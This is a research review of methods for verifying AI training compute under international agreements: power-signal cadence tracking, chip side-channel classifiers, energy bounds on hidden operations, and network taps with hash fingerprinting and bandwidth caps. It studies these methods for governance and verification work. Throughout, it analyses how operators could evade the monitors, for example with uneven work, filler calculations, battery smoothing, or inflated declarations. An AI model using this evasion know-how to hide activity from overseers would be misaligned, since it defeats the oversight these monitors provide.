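Suppose a training run's cadence scores 1.6 in every frame but shifts to the next frequency halfway through. A path that stayed at the first frequency would score about zero in the last 18 frames and lose 29 points, while a path that followed the shift would lose only one. In a recording of inference, the strongest frequency jumps at random, so a path that followed it would lose points in almost every frame.

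There are about 10^49 possible paths. The tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best path to each frequency in each frame. It finds the best path overall after about 18,500 comparisons.

The tracker finds a best path even in pure noise, so it needs a threshold score for detecting training. The researchers scored simulated recordings without the large training run and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. In their illustration, the threshold is about 0.91, and a recording of inference scores 0.73. A path that stays at one frequency would reach 0.91 if that frequency were about 2.5 times as strong as the median.

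Most of these tests used only 200 training-free recordings, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. The real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%. At a real site, a verifier would need recordings of that site's ordinary work and would have to know that no large training run was under way when they were made.

### How good does the meter have to be?

If the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs from a single five-minute window, however much the cadence drifted. A test for a fixed frequency did nearly as well when the cadence was steady, detecting 98% of runs, but it detected only 59% when the cadence typically drifted by 0.1 cycles a second and 23% when it drifted by 0.4. An approximation of the best possible test, which was given the exact statistics of both kinds of recording, detected every run, so the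 tracker has little room to improve on undisguised training.

A modest meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The detection rate fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with averaging over a full second, even at 20 readings a second. A one-second average of a one-second cycle always includes the complete high and low phases, so it barely changes. A half-second average preserves about 64% of the swing.

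Meters that filter out rapid changes before each reading would need to take about 3.4 readings a second. The detection rate also falls if the wiring between the chips and the meter suppresses frequencies close to the cadence. In the worst case tested, it roughly halved.

Routine power records may still be too coarse to identify AI training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its racks average their power readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value only every few seconds. Even if Meta handed over every record, a verifier couldn't see a power pattern that repeats every second.

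### Three false alarms a day

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, and a day has 288 of them. A site that never trains anything would trigger an average of 2.9 false alarms a day, and the chance of a day without any would be under 6% (0.99^288). With 1,000 such sites, inspectors would face an average of 2,880 false alarms a day.

The verifier could raise the threshold until false alarms became rare. But a disguised run may show only slightly more rhythm than inference in any one window, and a high threshold would discard this weak evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead combine the windows in a running test. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 training-free windows and turn its rank into a factor:

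factor = 1 / (2√p),

where p is the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. (To keep p above zero, they count the new window too.)

| Window's rank among training-free windows | Factor |
|---|---|
| In the middle | 0.71 |
| At the top 10% mark | 1.6 |
| At the top 1% mark | 5 |
| Above all 5,000 | 35 |

The test keeps a running product that starts at 1, multiplies it by each new factor, and raises an alarm when it passes 1,000. An obvious training run that ranks above all 5,000 windows twice in a row would trigger the alarm after ten minutes, since 35 × 35 is more than 1,000. A run that only reaches the top 1% mark each time would take five windows.

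For a site without training, the factors average 1, so their product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that a gambler ever multiplies their stake by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how long the game lasts. The verifier can therefore watch for as long as necessary without the chance of a false alarm exceeding 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms (0.15%), consistent with the 0.1% target.

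The guarantee covers one continuous test, but a verifier would probably have to restart the test from time to time. Most factors at an innocent site are below 1, so their product shrinks to almost zero over a day. If an obvious training run began the next morning, the product would first have to grow back, and the alarm would typically take about 90 minutes instead of ten.

With a fresh test every day, 1,000 sites would produce about one false alarm a day, down from 2,880. But if only one of those sites had a hidden run, an alarm on the first day would still be at least as likely to be false as true. Outage detectors have the same base-rate problem.

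The calculation also assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. If a machine that isn't training AI draws power in a regular rhythm all afternoon, its factors multiply just as a training run's would. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove this kind of systematic error, which is also true of Augur's tests for blocked websites.

### How much does hiding cost?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham then assumed that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked and changed the training to avoid it. They tested eight strategies at a total of 46 settings. The tracker still caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. The fixed-frequency tests did much worse, missing up to 88% of windows under a strategy that didn't slow the training.

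Only two kinds of change caused the tracker real trouble. One inserts irregular pauses, which waste time. The other makes the amount of work vary from step to step, and the researchers tested two forms of it:

| Strategy | Five-minute windows missed | Day-long runs missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses | Up to 24% | Not tested | 159% more time |
| Uneven work, first form | 55% | None | 267% more computation |
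| Uneven work, second form | 73% | 13% | 93% more computation |

Uneven work keeps the chips busy, so it costs no speed, but the model learns less from the same amount of data. A common approximation for the progress made in one step is

progress = B / (B + N),

where B is the amount of data in the step and N depends on how noisy the training signal is. In the researchers' experiment, N was about 14 batches. A step with ten batches would then achieve 42% of the maximum progress, and a step with 100 batches 88%. The larger step uses ten times the data for about twice the progress.

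The researchers measured these overheads by training a language model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Further tuning reduced the overhead of the second form from 93% to 81%. The overhead at larger scales could be quite different, because the formula predicts a smaller one if N is large compared with the usual step. But the formula is only a rough guide. It predicted an overhead of 163% for the first form, and the measured overhead was 267%.

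Longer observation helps against most disguises. The running test detected 68% of runs using the first form of uneven work within an hour and all within six hours. For the second form, it detected 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. It missed the other 26 of 200 runs, and 25 of those showed so little rhythm that the test would not be expected to detect them however long it ran. A more thorough version of the tracker, which adds up the evidence from all paths, raised detection of the second form only from 28% to 36% of windows.

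If training took 93% longer, a run that normally took three months would take nearly six on the same chips. That delay would probably deter a company trying to beat its competitors. A government that considered the model vital to its security might accept the delay, although the longer run would give inspectors and informants more time to discover it.

### What can a sensor on a single chip add?

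Meters closer to the chips can detect more than the cadence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. Of their 1,610 recordings, 930 show ordinary work by 17 language models and 25 other programs, and 680 show disguised training.

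Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. It first classifies a recording as AI work or other computing, then classifies the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category.

The best clue was a brief dip in current when the chip updates the model's numbers. The current dips because this step depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on its arithmetic. The classifier doesn't need all 10 million readings. Its accuracy was still 95% with about 38,000 readings a second, but that is far more than a typical facility meter takes.

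The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the models for which the study gives figures. The study tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which mixes small updates to part of a model into long stretches of inference. Adding a separate check for the dip in current raised this to at least 98%.

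In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used no external probe. Once a second, they read nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the time windows without training.

If the classifier's errors were spread evenly over time, a chip never used for training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day, with each 30-second window counted separately. In practice, the errors would cluster around particular kinds of work. The classifier made no mistakes on undisguised jobs similar to those it had learned.

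The researchers improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. New disguises often worked at first, but the classifier caught every one once it had seen examples. In the last round, the designers of the disguises could study the previous classifier in detail. The updated classifier detected 43–87% of the training hidden by disguises from this round that it had not seen before.

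These results depend on genuine counter readings. An operator who controls the software could report invented values, so Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs tamper-resistant hardware. An external probe avoids this problem, but the verifier would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site.

Combining wall-socket power measurements with the chip's own counters could work better than using either alone. When Rahman and Tajdari also measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket, they found that some disguises made the rest of the machine work harder, which the chip's counters did not register. The rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts under these disguises, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary jobs.

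### A classifier that flagged permitted work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to 23.4 hours of new recordings, also from an H200. One classifier had learned only from recordings of ordinary work, while the other, a "hardened" version, had also learned from recordings of disguised training.

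| Work on the chip | Ordinary classifier: share flagged as training | Hardened classifier: share flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 100% | 100% |
| Generating answers | 0% | 0% |
| Processing prompts | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training hidden beside inference, hardest case | 0% | 100% |

The third row matters because the chip must process the user's prompt before a language model can answer, and some operators use separate servers for this step. The hardened classifier would label those servers as training for as long as they ran. The ordinary classifier would not, but it would miss the hidden run completely.

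The hardened classifier probably came to treat prompt processing itself as a sign of training. Some of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises mix training with inference that resembles prompt processing, and the classifier learned to label the mixture as training. A lack of examples doesn't explain the difference, because all of their recordings of inference show similar work. The rebuilt classifiers aren't exact copies of the originals, since their accuracy on the original recordings was 91% instead of 97%.

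Kimpson also tried the opposite approach of recording the operator's declared work on the chip and flagging anything that looks different. This detector can be built without examples of training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for most of that time and generated answers for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out several false alarms an hour during real use.

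Mistakes in the recordings can ruin the method. When they left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. It was more dangerous to leave idle time out of the recordings that taught the monitor what was normal but include it in those that set its threshold. The threshold then rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, but because it also raised no false alarms, it looked from the outside as if it was working perfectly.

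A verifier can check whether the monitor works by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the broken one flagged 0.17%. But an operator might secretly train while inspectors make the recordings that set the monitor's threshold. When training made up about 5% of those recordings, the monitor stopped detecting the hardest hidden run but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test therefore has to include work that resembles disguised training, and inspectors need to control the site while they make the recordings.

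### Batteries, filler work and innocent rhythms

The most serious threat to cadence detection at the facility meter may be equipment that data center operators install for other reasons. *EasyRider* reports that an H100 chip's power drops by about 80% when it stops computing to communicate, and grid operators don't want tens of thousands of chips doing that at once. The paper proposes storing energy in each rack so that changes lasting milliseconds reach the grid spread over 30 seconds or more. This could hide a cadence of one cycle a second from the meter.

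Such equipment need not be expensive. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype that uses $3,500 worth of parts and needs no changes to the training software. At that price, the parts for a 150-megawatt site would cost about $52 million, or roughly $500 for each of 100,000 chips. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid-connection requirements that limit oscillating demand, so an honest operator might have to install something similar.

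Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not simulate storage that flattens the load completely. They suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the rhythm is still present. A meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm to cancel the swings. If the storage is inside the racks, however, the verifier needs access to the racks.

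Software can smooth the load as well. Meta runs filler calculations whenever its chips would otherwise draw little power. Ardestani and colleagues report that this "completely mitigated" the site-wide power pulses from training and slowed the work by less than 3%. Oracle uses a similar technique, and its *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says that the smoothing hardware built into some newer Nvidia racks wears out after one or two years.

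If filler work hid training from the tracker, evasion would require less than 3% more time instead of 93% more computation. In the simulation, partly filling in the low-power phases did not hide training, so a faint rhythm may remain even when the pulses are too small to worry engineers. Testing the tracker on Meta's readings, which neither study did, would be one of the most useful remaining experiments.

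Equipment that isn't training a model can also draw power in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five examples, including a power controller that switches up and down, a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three classifiers flagged all five as training at least 97% of the time. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because no meter can distinguish two loads with the same power pattern.

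The power controller is a real concern because the researchers found such a rhythm in measurements from an A100 chip. In a large cluster, the rhythms from separate chips' controllers should mostly cancel out. A verifier could list each site's known rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do, but an operator who knew the list could hide training by moving its cadence to a listed frequency.

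Some training has no suitable cadence to detect. When the researchers simulated a run whose chips were not synchronized, two of the three classifiers detected only 47% and 59% of the recordings, though the third detected them all. The tracker would also miss runs with very slow steps, such as a four-second cycle, because they fall below the lowest frequency it searches. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

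All the facility-level results also depend on the simulation. The simulation's model of training uses published measurements, but the researchers chose the strength of the inference fluctuations and had no real recordings to check them against. If real inference is more rhythmic than the simulated version, there will be more false alarms. Measurements from a single chip can't settle this. On one A100, the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for.

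Finally, a real agreement might permit small training runs, which also have a rhythm. The tracker can detect the rhythm but can't show whether the run is above or below a legal limit. Adding up the site's electricity use doesn't fully solve this problem, because power draw only weakly limits how much computation could be hidden, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

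## Can a power meter show how much computing was done?

The tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* can't check a run against a legal limit on computing, because it detects how regularly the chips exchange results, not how many calculations they do in between. Kimpson's single-chip monitor doesn't measure the amount of computing either. It flags anything that looks different from the declared work, and it even flagged a run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged.

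*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate the operations used in training. A parameter-based estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they achieve.

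The verifier would normally have to get these figures from the operator. The share of top speed is especially uncertain because, according to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1% to about 90%. A power meter seems to avoid the need for these figures, since every operation uses energy, so the total energy should limit the number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how tight that limit is.

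### Why energy doesn't fix the number of operations

They divide a chip's power into two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The overhead is what the equipment draws even when it isn't calculating, for example through leakage current and cooling. If the energy per operation were constant, a verifier could subtract the overhead and divide. But it depends on four things that the operator chooses and the meter can't show. The researchers measured three of them on an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020:

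| Operator's choice | Most expensive option compared with cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, for example) | 13.5 times |
| Data | 1.9 times |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (estimated, not measured) |
| Use of memory | 1.04 times |

A chip needs much larger circuits to multiply 32-bit numbers than 8-bit ones. The values of the numbers also affect power use, because transistors use energy mainly when they switch. If a chip multiplies only zeros, its inputs never change, but if 0101 and 1010 alternate, every bit flips each time. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggested that random data raises a chip's power because of these bit flips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an A100 test in which random values drew 67% more power than fixed ones, although the chip worked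 4% more slowly, so each operation used about 74% more energy.

Energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage. Chips run at around one volt, and operators can raise or lower this by roughly 10%, so energy per operation can vary by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

Memory made little difference in this test because a large multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. The effect could be much larger for work that constantly fetches new numbers, since reading from main memory takes about 100 times as much energy as reading from memory inside the processor.

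Across the combinations Kimpson and colleagues tested, a trillion operations took between 0.79 and 19.5 joules. The same amount of energy could therefore power about 25 times as many operations in one case as in another. A more accurate meter wouldn't narrow this range, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one.

Researchers who measure the severity of shutdowns have a similar problem. The forged replies from Iran's gateway led Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka to conclude that counts of visible machines don't reliably measure how severe a shutdown is. Energy is a better proxy in one respect, because no operator can run a calculation without using energy, whereas a gateway can easily forge millions of replies.

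### How much work could an operator hide?

Suppose an operator declares a job, and the verifier confirms that it ran and in which number format. The verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the job needed, so they can raise an alarm only if the total energy used exceeds the most that an honest job could have used. A cheating operator would run the declared job with as little energy as possible and use the remaining energy below that limit for hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared job leaves free.

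The bound on hidden work is the smaller of these two limits:

- energy limit = (h·(r_max − r_min) + u) / c
- time limit = (1 − h)·g

Both limits, and the bound β, are shares of the chip's capacity, meaning the most operations it could do in the period using the declared number format. The other symbols are:

- h: the share of that capacity that the declared job uses
- r_max and r_min: the highest and lowest possible energy per declared operation
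- u: the uncertainty in the overhead energy, divided by the capacity
- c: the lowest possible energy per hidden operation
- g: the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one

In an invented example, a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations in the period, and the operator declares 400 trillion. Each trillion declared operations could use 1 or 2 joules, depending on the data, and overhead could use 100 to 200 joules. An honest job might use up to 400 × 2 + 200 = 1,000 joules. A cheating operator could do the same job with 400 × 1 + 100 = 500 joules, leaving 500 joules for hidden work. If each trillion hidden operations uses 1 joule, that is enough for 500 trillion. The chip has time for 600 trillion more operations at the same speed, so energy is the tighter limit and β is 0.5.

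The result changes with the size of the declared job:

| Declared operations (trillions) | Hidden operations the energy allows | Hidden operations the time allows | Most that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 900 | 200 |
| 400 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| 450 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| 800 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |

A larger declared job makes undeclared work easier to hide but leaves less time for it. The operator chooses how much to declare, so the verifier has to plan for the worst case, which here is 55% of capacity.

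### From 0.41 to 1.16 times capacity

For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic, which took 1.10 to 2.19 joules per trillion operations. The overhead was uncertain by 41 watts, partly because a chip that has just finished heavy work draws more power than a cold one.

To find the least energy that hidden work could use, the researchers ran the same declared job in a series of 10-second periods and added more and more hidden multiplications. Each trillion extra 8-bit operations added about half a joule. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure, because it would have attributed to the hidden work some of the power that the chip draws anyway.

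With these values, the hidden work could be at most 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period with 16-bit numbers. This worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the A100's top speed with 8-bit numbers is twice its top speed with 16-bit ones, and the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers in the remaining 58% of the time. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, the bound would be 0.66.

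This bound assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use their minimum energy at the same time, which may be impossible, so the researchers tested what an operator could do in practice. In an honest run, the chip did the declared calculations on data that needed a lot of energy and then sat idle. In a cheating run, it did the same number of calculations on data that needed less energy and added hidden 8-bit operations until the total energy matched that of the honest run. The largest amount of hidden work that stayed below the alarm level was 0.41 times capacity, compared with the 0.72 that the formula allowed for a declared job of that size.

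The hidden operations in this test used 0.54 joules per trillion, almost as little as multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. In the researchers' measurements, parts of a real language model running on real text used at least 2.5 joules per trillion operations. At that rate, the same energy would have powered operations at only about 0.09 times capacity. The test therefore shows that an operator can hide many operations, but not that it can hide useful AI work on the same scale.

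The real bound could be looser for two other reasons. The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock speed, which barely varied during the measurements. An operator who could change it might find settings that use less energy for the same computation. The researchers also used the chip's built-in energy counter. A meter on the power supply would also register losses and cooling, which would add to the uncertainty in the overhead.

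### What would the operator have to allow?

Each extra condition makes the bound tighter:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Worst-case hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at a known clock speed and with known memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
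| The chip was already warmed up and in use | 0.059 |

A verifier could check declared work by repeating randomly chosen segments on trusted chips and seeing whether the results roughly match. The operator would have to provide the program, the data and saved versions of the model. Results may not match exactly even if the operator is honest, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small cluster that both sides have secured, so that the verifier can run the tests without taking the operator's secrets away.

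If the verifier also measures the energy used, the operator can no longer pretend that data took more energy to process than it did. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found that three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, and assumed a gap of 0.05 joules per trillion operations. With a gap of 0.2 joules, which they use to represent chips from different manufacturers, the bound would rise from 0.34 to about 0.54.

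The clock speed is the biggest obstacle. It largely determines the voltage, so if the operator ran the work at a different speed from the verifier, the energy used could differ by a factor of about 1.5. The bound would then stay near 1, and rerunning the work would achieve almost nothing. Chips could report their speed through tamper-resistant software, data centers could lock it, or an antenna might pick it up from the chip's radio emissions, but none of these methods is ready for use.

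Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might also exaggerate its declared work, either by declaring the same job several times or by submitting a program with useless calculations that it never ran. In the invented example, if 100 of the 400 trillion declared operations never took place, the operator would save another 100 joules and could hide 600 trillion operations instead of 500 trillion. Verifiers could look for duplicate jobs and analyze the code, but Baker and colleagues expect the useless calculations to be the hardest to detect.

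The third condition in the table is an assumption about what a cheater wants, because the verifier can't inspect the hidden work. It is based on two tests with parts of one language model, and other useful work might need less energy. The last condition is easier to justify, because a chip running the declared job can't be cold. About 70% of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, and a trusted measurement of it would cut the total to 0.030.

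### From a share of capacity to a legal limit

A small share of a large site can still be a large training run. The table shows how long the hidden work would take to reach two legal limits at an imaginary site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second:

| Hidden share of capacity | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 1 day | 10 days |
| 0.41 | 3 days | 28 days |
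| 0.34 | 3 days | 34 days |
| 0.059 | 20 days | 196 days |

The times are only illustrative, because they come from applying results from single A100s to a whole site of faster chips. Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole data center, where an operator could also choose how to divide declared and hidden work among the chips.

Under the strictest conditions, the verifier could rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations in three months at the larger site, but not one of 10^25. At a site with 10,000 chips, hiding even 10^25 operations would take 196 days. If the verifier had only a meter and the number format, it could no longer rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations at the larger site after about a day, or one of 10^26 after about ten days.

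The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations is becoming more relevant. New York and California both use 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026), but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most of the Claude models released this year took less than that to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

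In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on compute verification. A commenter replied that the word "most" does not rule out that the strongest models used more.

Verifiers could also count the hours that chips are active. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing these with the hours that the declared work should take if the operator runs it efficiently. For example, 10^25 operations would take 5.6 million chip-hours on chips running at 50% of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the meters showed 6.9 million, the operator could have used the extra time for another 2.5 × 10^24 undeclared operations. But an honest operator who reached only 40% of top speed would also need 6.9 million hours. Baker and colleagues therefore propose helping operators run their work more efficiently, so that fewer honest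 operators trigger an alarm.

They conclude that external sensors best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. They expect this to hold mainly in the early years of an agreement, before more efficient methods and larger data centers make that share enough for a dangerous model.

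## What can traffic in and out of a data center reveal?

The data on the chips' cables shows what the chips are working on much more directly than a power meter's record of their electricity use. A verifier can copy this data with a network tap, a device that duplicates the traffic on a cable and lets the original continue.

A network telescope also records traffic, but it collects stray packets that arrive without their senders' agreement. The traffic between a data center's chips never reaches an outsider, and public internet data shows little of what crosses the external link. The verifier therefore has to install the recorder, make sure that no cable bypasses it, and guard it for as long as the agreement lasts. The verifier also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the recorder, and the operator has to trust that it won't leak the operator's models or its customers' data.

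There is a precedent in finance. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026) that the German stock exchange uses dozens of devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic, because regulators need complete records of traders who may have something to hide. But rival states, unlike the exchange and its traders, have no common regulator.

### Outside links and inside links

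Cankaya compares several places for taps, using a standard group of 256 Nvidia chips as the example:

| Where the tap sits | Traffic to handle | Cost as a share of the site | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the data center and the world | Under 1 gigabit a second | Under 0.01% | Prompts, answers, commands and incoming data |
| Between chips and storage | About 3,000 gigabits a second | 0.3–0.5% | Which data and models the chips load and save |
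| Between groups of chips | About 205,000 gigabits a second | 0.2–1.5% | Parts of the computation itself |

The first figure assumes that the chips are serving users at full speed. They would produce about 385,000 tokens a second, each sent in about 250 bytes of text, nearly all of it metadata such as the model's name, for a total of 0.77 gigabits a second. A site with 200,000 chips would need about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times as heavy, Cankaya estimates that the recording equipment would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

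The links between groups of chips can carry over 250,000 times as much traffic, so nobody could store all of it. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every optical cable to divert 5–10% of the light. A switch would then connect one randomly chosen cable at a time to the recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per group of chips, or 0.2% of the group's price.

Such a small sample can still be useful because the operator can't predict which data it will include. A single captured update from a training run is practically unique, so the verifier can check whether it belongs to the declared run by repeating part of the calculation. As in an opinion poll, the number of samples matters more than their share of the total.

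Random sampling doesn't help if the traffic never crosses a tapped cable. Many racks connect 72 chips with copper cables, and an optical splitter can't divert their electrical signals. Cankaya expects that tapping copper would need the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation. Google's largest groups contain more than 9,000 chips, enough for an entire frontier training run, so taps between these groups could miss the run. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap individual chips' connections, which carry terabytes a second.

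### How different are training and inference?

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a study published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how much traffic differs between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model sends 1.34 terabytes of corrections after every step, at two bytes per parameter, and receives the same amount. In inference, the copies don't need to communicate with each other, and each one exchanges only text with its users.

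| | Training | Inference on 72 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.68 terabytes per step | 2 bytes per token |
| Speed | One step every 10 seconds | 720,000 tokens a second |
| Traffic | 268 gigabytes a second | 1.4 megabytes a second |

Training therefore needs about 190,000 times as much communication as inference, assuming two bytes per token. With Cankaya's 250 bytes per token, inference would need 180 megabytes a second and the ratio would fall to about 1,500. That is still a large difference, but a verifier has to know where the operator adds the packaging before choosing a limit.

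The contrast between training and inference also holds only for traffic between copies of the model. Within a server, both need fast connections, so Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic there could distinguish them.

### Fingerprints for later checks

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, describes how a verifier could check the external traffic without receiving a copy of it. The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data with a public formula. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone.

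The system works in four steps:

1. A device at the data center's external connection removes ways to hide messages in the traffic. It replaces certain technical fields in each packet with random values and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
2. It calculates a hash for each batch of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result gives the same hash.

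The chance of finding a misreported record rises with the number of random checks. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, however much traffic the site handles. If the operator misreports only 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%, and the verifier would need about ten times as many checks to bring it back to 96%.

The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which is its main advantage over security features inside the chips. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. For the random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

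The verifier might still try to guess the data. If each hash covered only one token, the verifier could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore recommends putting about ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash over many packets.

Storage would be affordable. In a deliberately wasteful scenario, 100,000 chips would produce about 1,260 petabytes of text and packaging a year. Hard drives to hold that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

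The check's biggest weakness is that repeated computations don't always match exactly, so it has to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to hide data. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would largely fix this, and DeepSeek released software for this purpose in April 2026.

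No one has yet built the complete device. The researchers' software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a single data-center link often carries 100 gigabits a second. Existing hardware can perform each step separately at 100 gigabits a second.

Even a perfect device would record only the network traffic entering and leaving the data center, so an operator could train a hidden model and keep it in the building. To use the model from outside, the operator would have to send its answers through the device, where they wouldn't match the declared model's output. But a model that sent out only a few short messages would be much harder to notice. The device also wouldn't record data carried out on disks or sent over a hidden radio link, so inspectors would have to secure the building as well.

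### Capping the connections

A bandwidth cap is simpler, because the verifier doesn't have to know what the data contains. If the connection between two groups of chips is fast enough for text but far too slow for training updates, the groups can answer users but can't efficiently train a model together.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this with two servers, each containing two Nvidia A100 chips:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
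|---|---|
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second |

The researchers propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second, at least 2,000 times lower than the rate in ordinary training. But their inference tests used light loads. The image model received only one request every two seconds, and twice as many would probably have pushed its peaks over the limit. Their own estimate for 72 busy chips, 1.4 megabytes a second, is also over the limit. A real agreement would have to adjust the limit to the size and workload of each group of chips.

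Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit. The verifier could permit occasional large transfers, or require the operator to load models through a trusted server that checks them first.

This prototype relies on the operator being honest, because the monitor is software running on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable." The monitor also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so it can miss short bursts, although a second alarm for the total volume per hour would catch larger transfers. A physical limiter controlled by the verifier would solve both problems.

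Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design that would divide a data center into "pods". Each pod would have about 72 chips, just enough to run today's biggest models, and a connection capped at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second. A router would send each user request to a random pod, so that pods couldn't easily pass intermediate results to a chosen partner. A model ten times larger than today's wouldn't fit in one pod during training, so several pods would have to exchange data constantly over the slow links.

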